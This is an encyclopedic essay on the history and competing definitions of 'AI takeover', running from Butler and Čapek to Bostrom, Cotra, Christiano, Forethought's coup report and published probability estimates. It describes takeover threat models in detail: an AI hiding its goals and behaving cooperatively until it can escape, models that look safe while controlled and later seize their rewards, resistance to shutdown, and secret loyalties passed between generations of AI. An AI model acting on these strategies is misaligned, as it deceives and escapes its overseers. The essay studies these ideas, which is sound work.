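# "AI takeover": the history and meanings of the term

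## From robot revolts in fiction to alignment research

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than people, hold decisive power. The idea began in fiction, usually as a robot revolt. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, later adopted the term for a risk they consider real. People do not always use the term for the same event.

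D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) fits two meanings of "AI takeover". An American government puts a supercomputer in charge of its defences to prevent war. The machine outgrows its design, takes control of the planet and kills people until the rest obey. "AI takeover" could refer to this seizure of power, carried out against human wishes through killing and threats. It could also refer to the earlier handover, in which people gave the decisions that mattered to a machine they could not overrule. In other stories, the handover happens gradually. If the computer had ruled mildly and never threatened anyone, only the second meaning would still apply.

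An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be malicious or even disobedient. Jones's computer, for example, does end war, but its makers had not wanted a dictator. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These ideas are often discussed together, but none of them implies a takeover. A misaligned system may be too weak to take over, and a superintelligence may do what people ask.

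### The idea before the phrase

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. According to TechSpot's *Takeover articles*, the letter, "Darwin among the Machines", may contain the first published argument for halting technical progress to keep machines from dominating humanity. Butler thought people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves each year. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes his prediction that machines would eventually "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". To prevent this, Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately.

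In Butler's letter, people do all the work of raising up the machines, which have no plans or grudges and do not revolt. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the revolt, along with the word "robot", from *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are manufactured workers who grow more capable, turn on their masters and kill all but one of them, and in doing so lose the secret of how to make more robots. The play is as much about labour and resentment as about technology, and it gave later writers their standard plot.

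Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture that a machine able to think and learn would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He did not explain how a machine that thinks better than people would come to rule them, and much of the later literature tries to do so.

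In 1959, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, described how a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion" of improvement. In 1970 he considered the suggestion that people could prevent such a machine "from taking over" by standing ready to cut its power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. Next it could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, locked up. Because each early step is advice that someone accepts, it is hard to say when people stop handing over control and the machine starts seizing it.

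In 1966, another early writer, Cade, described how rivalry between nations could lead them to hand control to computers. In Cade's account, a computer that advised a government would be most useful if it had all the information and the fewest restrictions. Major nations would therefore have to choose between surrendering control to "mechanical ministers" and submitting to nations that already had.

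Cinema mostly followed Čapek, with exceptions. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew because it concludes that their readiness to shut it down endangers the mission, rather than out of hatred. Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator* (1984), became the better-known image. It turns on humanity as soon as it becomes self-aware and uses armed robots to fight a long war. Although HAL controls only one spaceship, its reasoning is much closer than Skynet's to what alignment researchers later worried about.

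Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, presented takeover as a forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought it almost inevitable. He expected economic pressure to drive automation and arms races to make weapons more autonomous. He also argued that, among machines that modify themselves, those that drifted towards a "will to survive" would be the most likely to resist being turned off. This argument doesn't require machines to start out hostile, and it deserves more attention than the book's reputation suggests. But Warwick also wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match, and the reviewer John Durant objected to this habit of treating machines as people. Durant answered that "we use the machines; they don't use us," and described the computers of the time as expressions of human power.

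### From "revolt" to "takeover"

It is hard to say who first wrote "AI takeover". The verb is older than the noun phrase. Besides Good, the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz used it in 1974, writing that an ultraintelligent machine "may take over and render the human race redundant". Muehlhauser's own label in 2012 was "machine takeover". The full phrase was in use by 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom headed a section of his book *Superintelligence* "An AI takeover scenario", and it is probably older. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a journal review of the book (Brundage, 2015), refers to "an AI takeover of the sort Bostrom is concerned with" without defining the phrase.

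Competing labels included "robot uprising" and "robot rebellion", which were common for fiction. The Daily Omnivore's *Cybernetic Revolt* (2011) defined its title as a scenario in which AI systems judge humans to be threatening, inferior or oppressive, and try to destroy or enslave them. Wikipedia's current English article "AI takeover" shares whole sentences with that text, so it was very likely once titled "Cybernetic revolt". RationalWiki, a sceptical website, has an entry called *Cybernetic revolt* that gives "Terminator argument" as another name for the idea.

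The older image of a revolt has lasted in several other languages. DBpedia's *AI takeover*, a database entry extracted from Wikipedia, lists the article's foreign-language titles. The Czech, Spanish and Russian titles refer to a revolt or rebellion of the machines, and the French title refers to a robot revolt. The Dutch title, *AI-overname*, directly matches the English.

The change of label matters because "revolt" implies servants with a grievance who openly break with their masters, while "takeover" specifies only who ends up in control. This made "takeover" a looser word, but a better fit for scenarios without a grievance. The 2011 text fit awkwardly under its heading about revolt. It explained that human aggression comes from evolution, that a machine could have any goals, and that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried less about deliberately hostile AI than about AI whose programmed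 goals turn out to be incompatible with human survival.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

*Superintelligence 8*, Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter for an online reading group, lists the six "superpowers" Bostrom thought most useful for taking control of the world: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI need not begin with all six, because it could use some to develop the others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research could build itself social skills.

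The scenario then runs through four phases.

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", an early system that can help to improve itself. At first they do most of the work, and its share grows.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as fast. By the end of this phase the system is "strongly superintelligent", in a line quoted by Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020).
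3. **Covert preparation.** The AI works out a robust plan for its long-term goals. It hides those goals from its programmers, who might otherwise shut it down, and behaves cooperatively. If people have confined it, it escapes.
4. **Overt implementation.** The AI has become so capable that it no longer needs secrecy, and it pursues its goals openly. It may kill people at the outset to remove opposition.

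The third phase matters most. In it, the AI understands that people could stop it but cannot yet prevent them from doing so, so a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still builds its account this way. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) puts covert action first among the likely features of such scenarios. Until the system is confident that a first strike would succeed, it would avoid alarming its developers or the wider world, and any visible action would probably serve to sow chaos or distract the people who matter most.

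Early critics mostly attacked the second phase. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the world. Brundage also cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought that growing complexity might block further gains. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Davis wrote that Bostrom compares a supercomputer beside a man to a man beside a mouse, "but what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" These doubts date from 2014 and 2015, when AI systems contributed almost nothing to AI research. Hanson's and Bengio's doubts concern how fast a takeover could come and whether a single system would lead it. Davis's doubt is more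 fundamental because it concerns the step from intelligence to power, which Turing left out.

### What Bostrom kept from fiction and what he dropped

In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) called *Superintelligence* "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical work. The sociologist Steve Fuller similarly complained, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that writers since Čapek had handled the same scenario with more sophistication, some of them under the name "runaway technology". He also asked why a story that set humans so neatly against machines had no cyborgs.

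The plot of Bostrom's scenario does resemble earlier fiction, since it keeps the single powerful machine, the secret plan and the sudden reversal. Muehlhauser found a close precedent in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a self-spreading program learns to improve itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow unobserved. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares openly returned to storytelling in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the book's second part as a "sci-fi parable", in which a superintelligent AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures.

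Bostrom based his argument on two theses instead of malice, the motive in most of the fiction. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only goal is to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful: staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving their technology and acquiring resources.

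A takeover needs both orthogonality and convergence. Quillette (2024), looking back at the book after ten years, bases the idea of a takeover on orthogonality alone, but that thesis shows only that a superintelligence might not share human values. A superintelligence that counted blades of grass and never resisted interruption would threaten nobody. Convergence explains why it would resist. Quillette's historical comparison is more helpful. In 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it could have conquered the world under a ruler like Genghis Khan, but it did not. An overwhelming advantage makes a takeover possible, but whether one happens depends on the goals of whoever holds that advantage.

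Takeover scenarios also stopped depending on robots. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called the belief that a takeover requires them a misconception spread by Hollywood and the media. He argued that the most destructive people in history gained control of large parts of the world by winning others over with words, not by being the strongest. An AI with internet access, he wrote, could spread backup copies of itself, raise money and recruit people through cyberattacks or blackmail, and persuade people on a large scale.

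*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis, counters that such a villain would be comically frail because it could not act physically without a machine or a human accomplice. It argues that people who fear such a villain overrate raw intelligence. The dependence on machines and accomplices is real and would give people chances to notice and refuse, but it is weaker as proof that a takeover cannot happen. Dictators also depend on accomplices for nearly everything, and Good's operators in 1970 would have helped their machine without knowing what they were part of.

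### Do machines need a drive to dominate?

AI researchers were somewhat impatient with Bostrom's book. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence called the fear of AI takeover a "Frankenstein complex". In 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily share the human appetite for dominance and resources, because natural selection shaped that appetite and nobody breeds AI systems that way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, similarly argued that engineers have no reason to build drives such as self-preservation into a machine, and that without them it would have no desire to take control.

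The objection that machines have no desire to rule succeeds against the Skynet scenario. Bostrom largely accepts that premise but replies that an AI could take over without such a desire. In his best-known illustration, an AI's only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, and they use materials that could become paperclips. Controlling people would solve both problems. Nobody has to program an AI to preserve itself, either, because even a program that exists only to win at chess cannot win once someone has turned it off.

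The reply establishes less than its supporters sometimes suggest. An agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would help it reach its goal. For example, owning a plantation would help a person who wants a cup of coffee, but people who want coffee go to the kitchen. The argument applies only if an AI system's goals are open-ended or long-term enough for large amounts of power to be useful, and if taking power looks more promising to the system than cooperating. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question, and alignment researchers built their more detailed scenarios of 2019 to 2022 around it. LeCun's version has held up less well than Pinker's, because companies now deliberately build systems that get past obstacles. The Argument's reviewer notes that an AI answering an ordinary question may draw up a research plan, carry it out and work around the errors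 it meets. This behavior is not a will to power, but it is the kind of persistent pursuit of a goal that Bostrom's reasoning starts from.

Pinker also argued that a culture of engineering safety would keep researchers from releasing a malign superintelligence by accident. On this point the two sides disagree more about institutions and testing than about the nature of minds. The covert phase of Bostrom's scenario directly challenges Pinker's argument, because the system behaves well for as long as its makers can correct it.

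By the 2020s the phrase was in common use in AI safety research. The *AI Futurism Reading List*, a syllabus from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a week to "misaligned AI takeover". The added adjective suggests that "AI takeover" alone no longer made clear which event a writer meant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, uses "AI takeover" for the risk that advanced AI is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. It lists "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger.

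## Three senses: AI seizes power, is handed it, or helps people seize it

In *Colossus*, people hand power to an AI, and the AI also seizes power. A third possibility is that a few people use AI to take power from everyone else. Writers agree that a seizure by AI is an AI takeover, but they disagree about whether a gradual handover is one. They usually give the human-led case another name.

### Seizure

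Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), described a full AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". An event can fit this description without any deaths, but the AI systems must act against the people in charge. Cotra's scenario ends in such a takeover and rests on three assumptions. First, AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can. Second, a known training method keeps working until models can do frontier science on their own. This method rewards a model for work that scores highly with human raters and on other measures. Third, the companies make sure that models behave well day to day but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra assumed the racing and the weak precautions to see what would happen without special effort, not because she believed in them. Under these assumptions, a model earns the most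 reward by looking safe while people control it. Once many copies of it run research that people can no longer follow, it can earn more by taking control of the rewards and stopping anyone who tries to take control back.

Bostrom's scenario had relied on AI with abilities far beyond any human's. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs with ordinary human ability could succeed in such an uprising, because there could be so many of them. He imagined a company training the first AI that can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that the computers used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed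 forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. By "defeat" Karnofsky meant that everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and he explicitly excluded subtle manipulation.

People could still try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expected the copies to behave well while they used deception, threats or genuine promises to recruit human allies, who would rent property and computers for them. His argument is weaker on coordination, because he supposed that the copies would act together against people and postponed the question of why. If AI systems stayed loyal to their various owners, hundreds of millions of them would be on opposing sides. So the argument shows that a seizure would not need a superintelligence, but not that any AI would try to seize power.

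In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophy paper from Oxford, Bales (2024) reserved "AI takeover" for AI systems "actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so". He set aside two other routes to disempowerment: people using AI to seize power for themselves, and AI making the world too complex for people to understand and shape. He also thought earlier writers had mostly argued that AI might gain power, and had neglected the step from there to people losing it.

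That step can look automatic, since power seems to be something that one side gains only when another loses it. Bales replied that "power" has two meanings here. Illegitimate power over other people does work that way. Power to get things done does not: a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while leaving everyone else healthier and more capable. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power to get things done, so it does not by itself imply that people lose anything. Bales distinguished three things they might lose:

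- Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. They might force people to work for them and forbid them to build a competing AI. A basketball coach also directs the players, but with their consent and for their benefit, so the coach does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build flourishing lives. An AI that took nearly all the land and energy could cause this without giving anyone an order.
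- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. AI systems might leave people in charge of the Earth and settle the rest of the galaxy, so that people lived well but had no say in most of what happened.

If AI systems seized power, they would not necessarily dominate, incapacitate and disenfranchise people. They would have reason to dominate people only if they were strong enough to do so but still weak enough for human labour to be useful or human resistance to be a threat. That stage may never come, and if it did, trade might serve the systems at less risk than force. Severe incapacitation or disenfranchisement is likely mainly if some AI systems have long-term goals on a huge scale. Bales judged the existing arguments for these conditions speculative. Someone can therefore accept that AI systems may gain great power without accepting that people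 would lose all of theirs.

### Gradual handover

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, opened *What failure looks like* (2019) by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The first part of the essay involves no revolt and starts from the idea that trial and error works better for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the result is hard to measure. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can try a huge number of strategies.

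In his story, institutions give AI systems measurable goals that stand in for what people want. Police forces aim for fewer complaints, and companies aim for profit. At first people do get richer. Later, the police keep complaints down by suppressing them and hiding failures, and investors who try to use their wealth are surrounded by advisers who only make them feel influential. People correct the measures for a time, until doing so becomes too complicated for human reasoning. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

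Even if they did agree, they might not be able to reverse course. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano said that people would by then have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves. They would have no alternative to it, and it could stop them. Almost none of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would want the change.

Christiano's story depends on AI systems pursuing the wrong measures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Voting, strikes and consumer choices help keep economies, cultures and states serving people, but the paper gives more weight to a less visible cause, which is that these systems have always needed human work and thought. Nobody has seen how these systems behave without that need.

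Pay for labour equals about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. People can buy what they want because they earn money from useful work, and businesses gain by supplying them. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does people's influence as customers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable through shares or welfare payments, but less and less of the economy responds to them. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

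Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, because it needed people to believe it and pass it on. Ideas that AI systems could produce and pass to one another would not depend on people in this way. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep some of their goodwill. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so. The failures would also make one another worse. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money on changing the laws and attitudes that protect workers.

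Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objected that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe, each change reinforcing the next, without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process, and Christiano expected populist movements and states that "really put on the brakes". But in both accounts competitive pressure overcomes the resistance. Jedlička is right that this might not happen, and that resistance could turn a quiet handover into open conflict.

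It also matters whether people could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone is not enough, since a city that depends completely on its waterworks can still dismiss the people who run it. Loose use of "disempowerment" hides such differences. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* complained that the paper showed that a broad range of outcomes was possible and then implied that they were bad, although some were good. Readers of Kulveit and colleagues could make the same mistake, because evidence that AI will replace workers does not show whether those workers will end up comfortable or destitute.

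### Whether a gradual handover counts

Alignment researchers have also used a broader definition than Cotra's or Bales's, in which AI takeover is a scenario where AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. It doesn't matter how the systems came to make those decisions, so Christiano's slow story counts as takeover. Christiano has used the word similarly in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, where he pictured AI "taking over" in a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

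Kulveit and colleagues, however, present gradual disempowerment "in contrast to the abrupt takeover scenarios commonly discussed in AI safety". Jedlička draws a similar contrast. Because "abrupt" leaves room for a takeover that is not abrupt, these usages do not quite contradict the broader definition. That definition is harder to apply if every AI system faithfully serves its owner and people still lose their influence. The problem then comes from how the systems and institutions interact, and it is unclear whether any AI has an undesirable goal. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as to AI systems.

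The main takeover scenarios differ in whether AI abilities jump suddenly or grow steadily, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals. The goals can be wrong because training rewarded the wrong thing and the system learned to pursue it (outer misalignment), or because the system ended up with some goal other than the one that training rewarded (inner misalignment).

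Bostrom's single superintelligence and Christiano's slow story can differ on all three variables. Bostrom's AI improves very quickly, acts alone and, in the inner-misaligned version, has an arbitrary goal picked up in training. Christiano's many systems improve gradually and pursue the poor measures people gave them. Because of these differences, Bostrom's AI puts itself beyond human control once it has improved itself enough, while the slow story has no clear point of no return. Christiano's systems might also leave some people alive, because good enough measures of human welfare would register mass deaths.

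"Speed" here means the speed of AI progress, not of the takeover. A sudden seizure of power can follow years of gradual progress. In the second part of Christiano's essay, for example, the abilities of many systems again grow steadily, but training has produced some that seek influence. They behave well at first because good behaviour earns them influence. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, many systems fail or stop cooperating at once, and people cannot recover.

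### AI-enabled power grabs

A dictator's soldiers, officials and workers can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, including in established democracies. It describes three routes:

- **AI loyal to one leader.** An army facing a dangerous rival might rush to replace soldiers with robots. Their training might tell them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.
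- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to build a hidden allegiance into their successors. Each generation would pass it on, until armies unknowingly deployed systems that had it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack into military systems or build new weapons.

The plotters would need to control only part of an army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. All three routes require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, but they do not depend on whether people can align AI. If people can, a leader could align it to himself. If they only believe they can, misaligned systems might carry out a successful coup for them and then seize power themselves.

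*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a January 2025 essay by Davidson that Forethought republished, questioned whether a human takeover would be the lesser evil. Davidson argued that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas companies train AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless and can monitor them far more closely. He therefore expected an average AI to behave better than an average person. But an average person would not take over the world, and an average AI might not either, so the comparison has to be between the people and AIs that would.

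If an AI seized power, its training would have failed somewhere, but Davidson thought the failure might be partial. Developers try to give an AI good values and also to make it accept correction, and a system could resist correction while still valuing much of what people value. A person who seized the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and would be more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson leaned towards thinking AI takeover less bad than human takeover, though he conceded that future models would train more on automated tasks, which reward success more than kindness.

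The main reply concerns this idea of partial failure. In comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader agreed with Davidson if alignment is easy but not if it is hard, because difficulty would both make AI takeover more likely and worsen the values of the AI that took over. Another commenter added that almost no competent person wants humanity extinct, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction, and that people under a tyrant could still hope for change. A further reply was that past tyrants needed other people, but one who could replace everyone with AI might not keep them alive.

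Davidson's case is much weaker if systems that resist correction usually have alien values too. His evidence came largely from models that developers had trained mainly to be pleasant and helpful, so it is weak evidence about systems trained mostly on long automated tasks.

### One state, three versions

Suppose, for simplicity, that the world has a single state, and that AI systems run its army and its ministries.

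In a rebellion, the AI systems follow their own goals. Military leaders give an order and the army ignores it, as Christiano imagined. The systems then lock ministers out of their offices and confine anyone who resists. In a general's coup, the army's AI systems obey one general, who uses them to depose the government. In a gradual drift, every system does its assigned job. The ministries raise growth and cut reported crime, and elections still take place. But ministers can no longer understand what the systems do, and every attempt to give them different aims fails because the state depends on them for money and advice.

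| Definition | Rebellion: AI follows its own goals | Coup: AI obeys one general | Drift: AI serves institutions nobody can redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: uprising or coup by AI systems | Yes | No, the coup is the general's | No |
| Karnofsky: AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone | Yes, if nobody escapes its control | No, the general is free | No |
| Bales: AI actively seizes power and disempowers humanity | Yes | No | No |
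| Broader definition: AI with undesirable goals makes the key decisions | Yes | No, the general decides | Yes, if the systems' own goals are undesirable |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | No, too abrupt | No, a person holds power | Yes, if people cannot reverse it |
| Forethought: AI-enabled coup | No | Yes | No |

None of the four definitions of takeover or defeat covers the general's coup, although it might look just like the rebellion. In both, robots surround the ministries, and a passer-by could not tell whose orders they were following. The drift looks like neither, but the broader definition can cover both it and the rebellion. The answers to three questions explain these results, and the questions are worth asking whenever someone uses the term.

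1. **Who decides afterwards?** The broader definition depends on this, along with the deciders' goals. It excludes the general's coup because a person ends up in charge.
2. **How did they get there?** Cotra, Karnofsky and Bales all describe AI systems acting against people. A peaceful handover does not fit, even if it leaves the same systems in control.
3. **Did any person intend it?** A coup has a plotter, whom audits and rules of command might stop. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents. It places much of the remedy downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs.

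People might also hand over power on purpose. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, one commenter imagined a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, serving as the "guardian" branch of a world government. It would have a fixed term, after which people could elect a different model or end the arrangement. The AI would make important decisions because people had knowingly asked it to, and if its goals were good, this would not count as a takeover even under the broader definition. If the guardian used force to stay on after its term, that would be a coup in Cotra's sense, even though people had chosen it for the role.

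## What a stated probability of AI takeover counts

In April 2023 Christiano answered the question "what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?" with several figures, including 22% for AI takeover, 20% for most people dying and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future. These figures are compatible because the events only partly overlap. AI systems could take over and leave people alive, and people could ruin their future without a takeover, for example through a war or a permanent dictatorship.

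### Christiano's figures from 2023

Christiano defined AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. Like the broader definition, his covers a gradual handover but not a coup by a person with obedient AI.

| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
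| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

"Powerful" means powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 22% chance of a takeover includes an 11% chance of one that most people survive. The 46% chance of a ruined future includes a 24% chance that the future is ruined without a takeover. Counted another way, it includes a 26% chance that the future is ruined but most people live through the first ten years.

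The first subtraction is the least reliable. A reader pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% had no stated time limit. If, in a further 3% of futures, takeovers killed most people after the ten years, most people would die in 14 out of 22 takeovers, or 64%. Christiano replied that he expected almost all of the takeover risk to fall within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. His reply mostly settles when takeovers would happen, but the deaths could still come later. Because the ten years start when powerful AI arrives, converting these figures into a risk by a given date requires a separate forecast of that arrival.

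Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate was closely related to his job, and he advised readers not to defer to him even on that. The difference between 20% and 22% is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 22% and 46% is probably meaningful.

All these estimates are for a world in which people try to prevent the worst. Christiano said his 15% would be more like 50% for the same event if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, though he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent situation.

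### How reporters and bloggers change the event

Christiano published the list largely because people had misread figures he gave on the *Bankless* podcast. He had given a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and had also spoken of "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) printed both remarks together. Al-Sibai's article used only the first, under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, which drops the lower end of the range and the word "takeover". The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50% instead. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that two researchers disagreed.

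Even careful writers sometimes conflate disempowerment with extinction. One blogger, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, multiplied five guesses: a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut it down, and 80% that it can then succeed. The product is 2.6%. The blogger first called this the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" and later called it the chance of extinction. But the last step counts disempowerment as success, so 2.6% is only an upper limit on the chance of extinction by this route.

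### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, prefers to ask about "violent misaligned AI takeover". He put the question to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom he understood to think there was about a one-in-a-million chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone by 2032. Greenblatt pointed out that people could reach such a number for very different reasons. They might think that AI matching top human experts won't exist by then, would be unable to take over, or won't ever be badly misaligned. Or they might think a takeover is plausible but would leave survivors, in which case they could consider extinction very unlikely and still see a substantial chance that billions die.

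Greenblatt used "violent" to mean that many people die or come to harm, and "misaligned" to mean that AI systems conspire against people and their countermeasures. His phrase excludes a bloodless takeover, a coup by a general with obedient robots, and chatbots that users trick into breaking their rules. It doesn't require extinction. He also asked Achiam to assume that expert-level AI exists by 2032, which separates disagreement about takeover from disagreement about when such AI will arrive.

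In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, autumn 2025), Greenblatt assumed that a takeover had happened and asked who would survive. He counted only takeovers in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, excluding cases where they acquire it through trades with people and largely honour those trades. He guessed that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that extinction was about 25% likely.

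Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth. AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, killing people as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint concern for humans might be enough. Greenblatt thought the AIs were about 85% likely to have some such concern, though it might still fail to protect anyone. He put extinction through industrial growth at 15%, and gave lower probabilities to extinction by AIs that want people dead and to extinction from killing during the takeover itself. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 26 percentage points to the average death toll and brings it to about half.

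These are guesses based on other guesses, and Greenblatt called the notes low-effort. One commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little at 10 to 15% at most. Another writer's figures implied that, on average, about 89% of people would die after a takeover. Turning a takeover estimate into an extinction estimate therefore requires a second forecast, which people dispute about as much as the first.

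### How much of the risk is takeover

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Three of the scenarios were takeovers: Bostrom's single superintelligence and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the results, published in 2021, the median respondent gave these three a combined 50%, which is easy to misread as the chance that a takeover will happen. On average, war and deliberate misuse got 26% and "other scenarios" 25%.

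A respondent who thought an AI catastrophe 10% likely would therefore have put takeover at about 5%. This figure is approximate because the survey described Christiano's slow story as people permanently losing "some influence over the future", which is weaker than losing power, and because some of the "other" answers were variants of the three takeover scenarios. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

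### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

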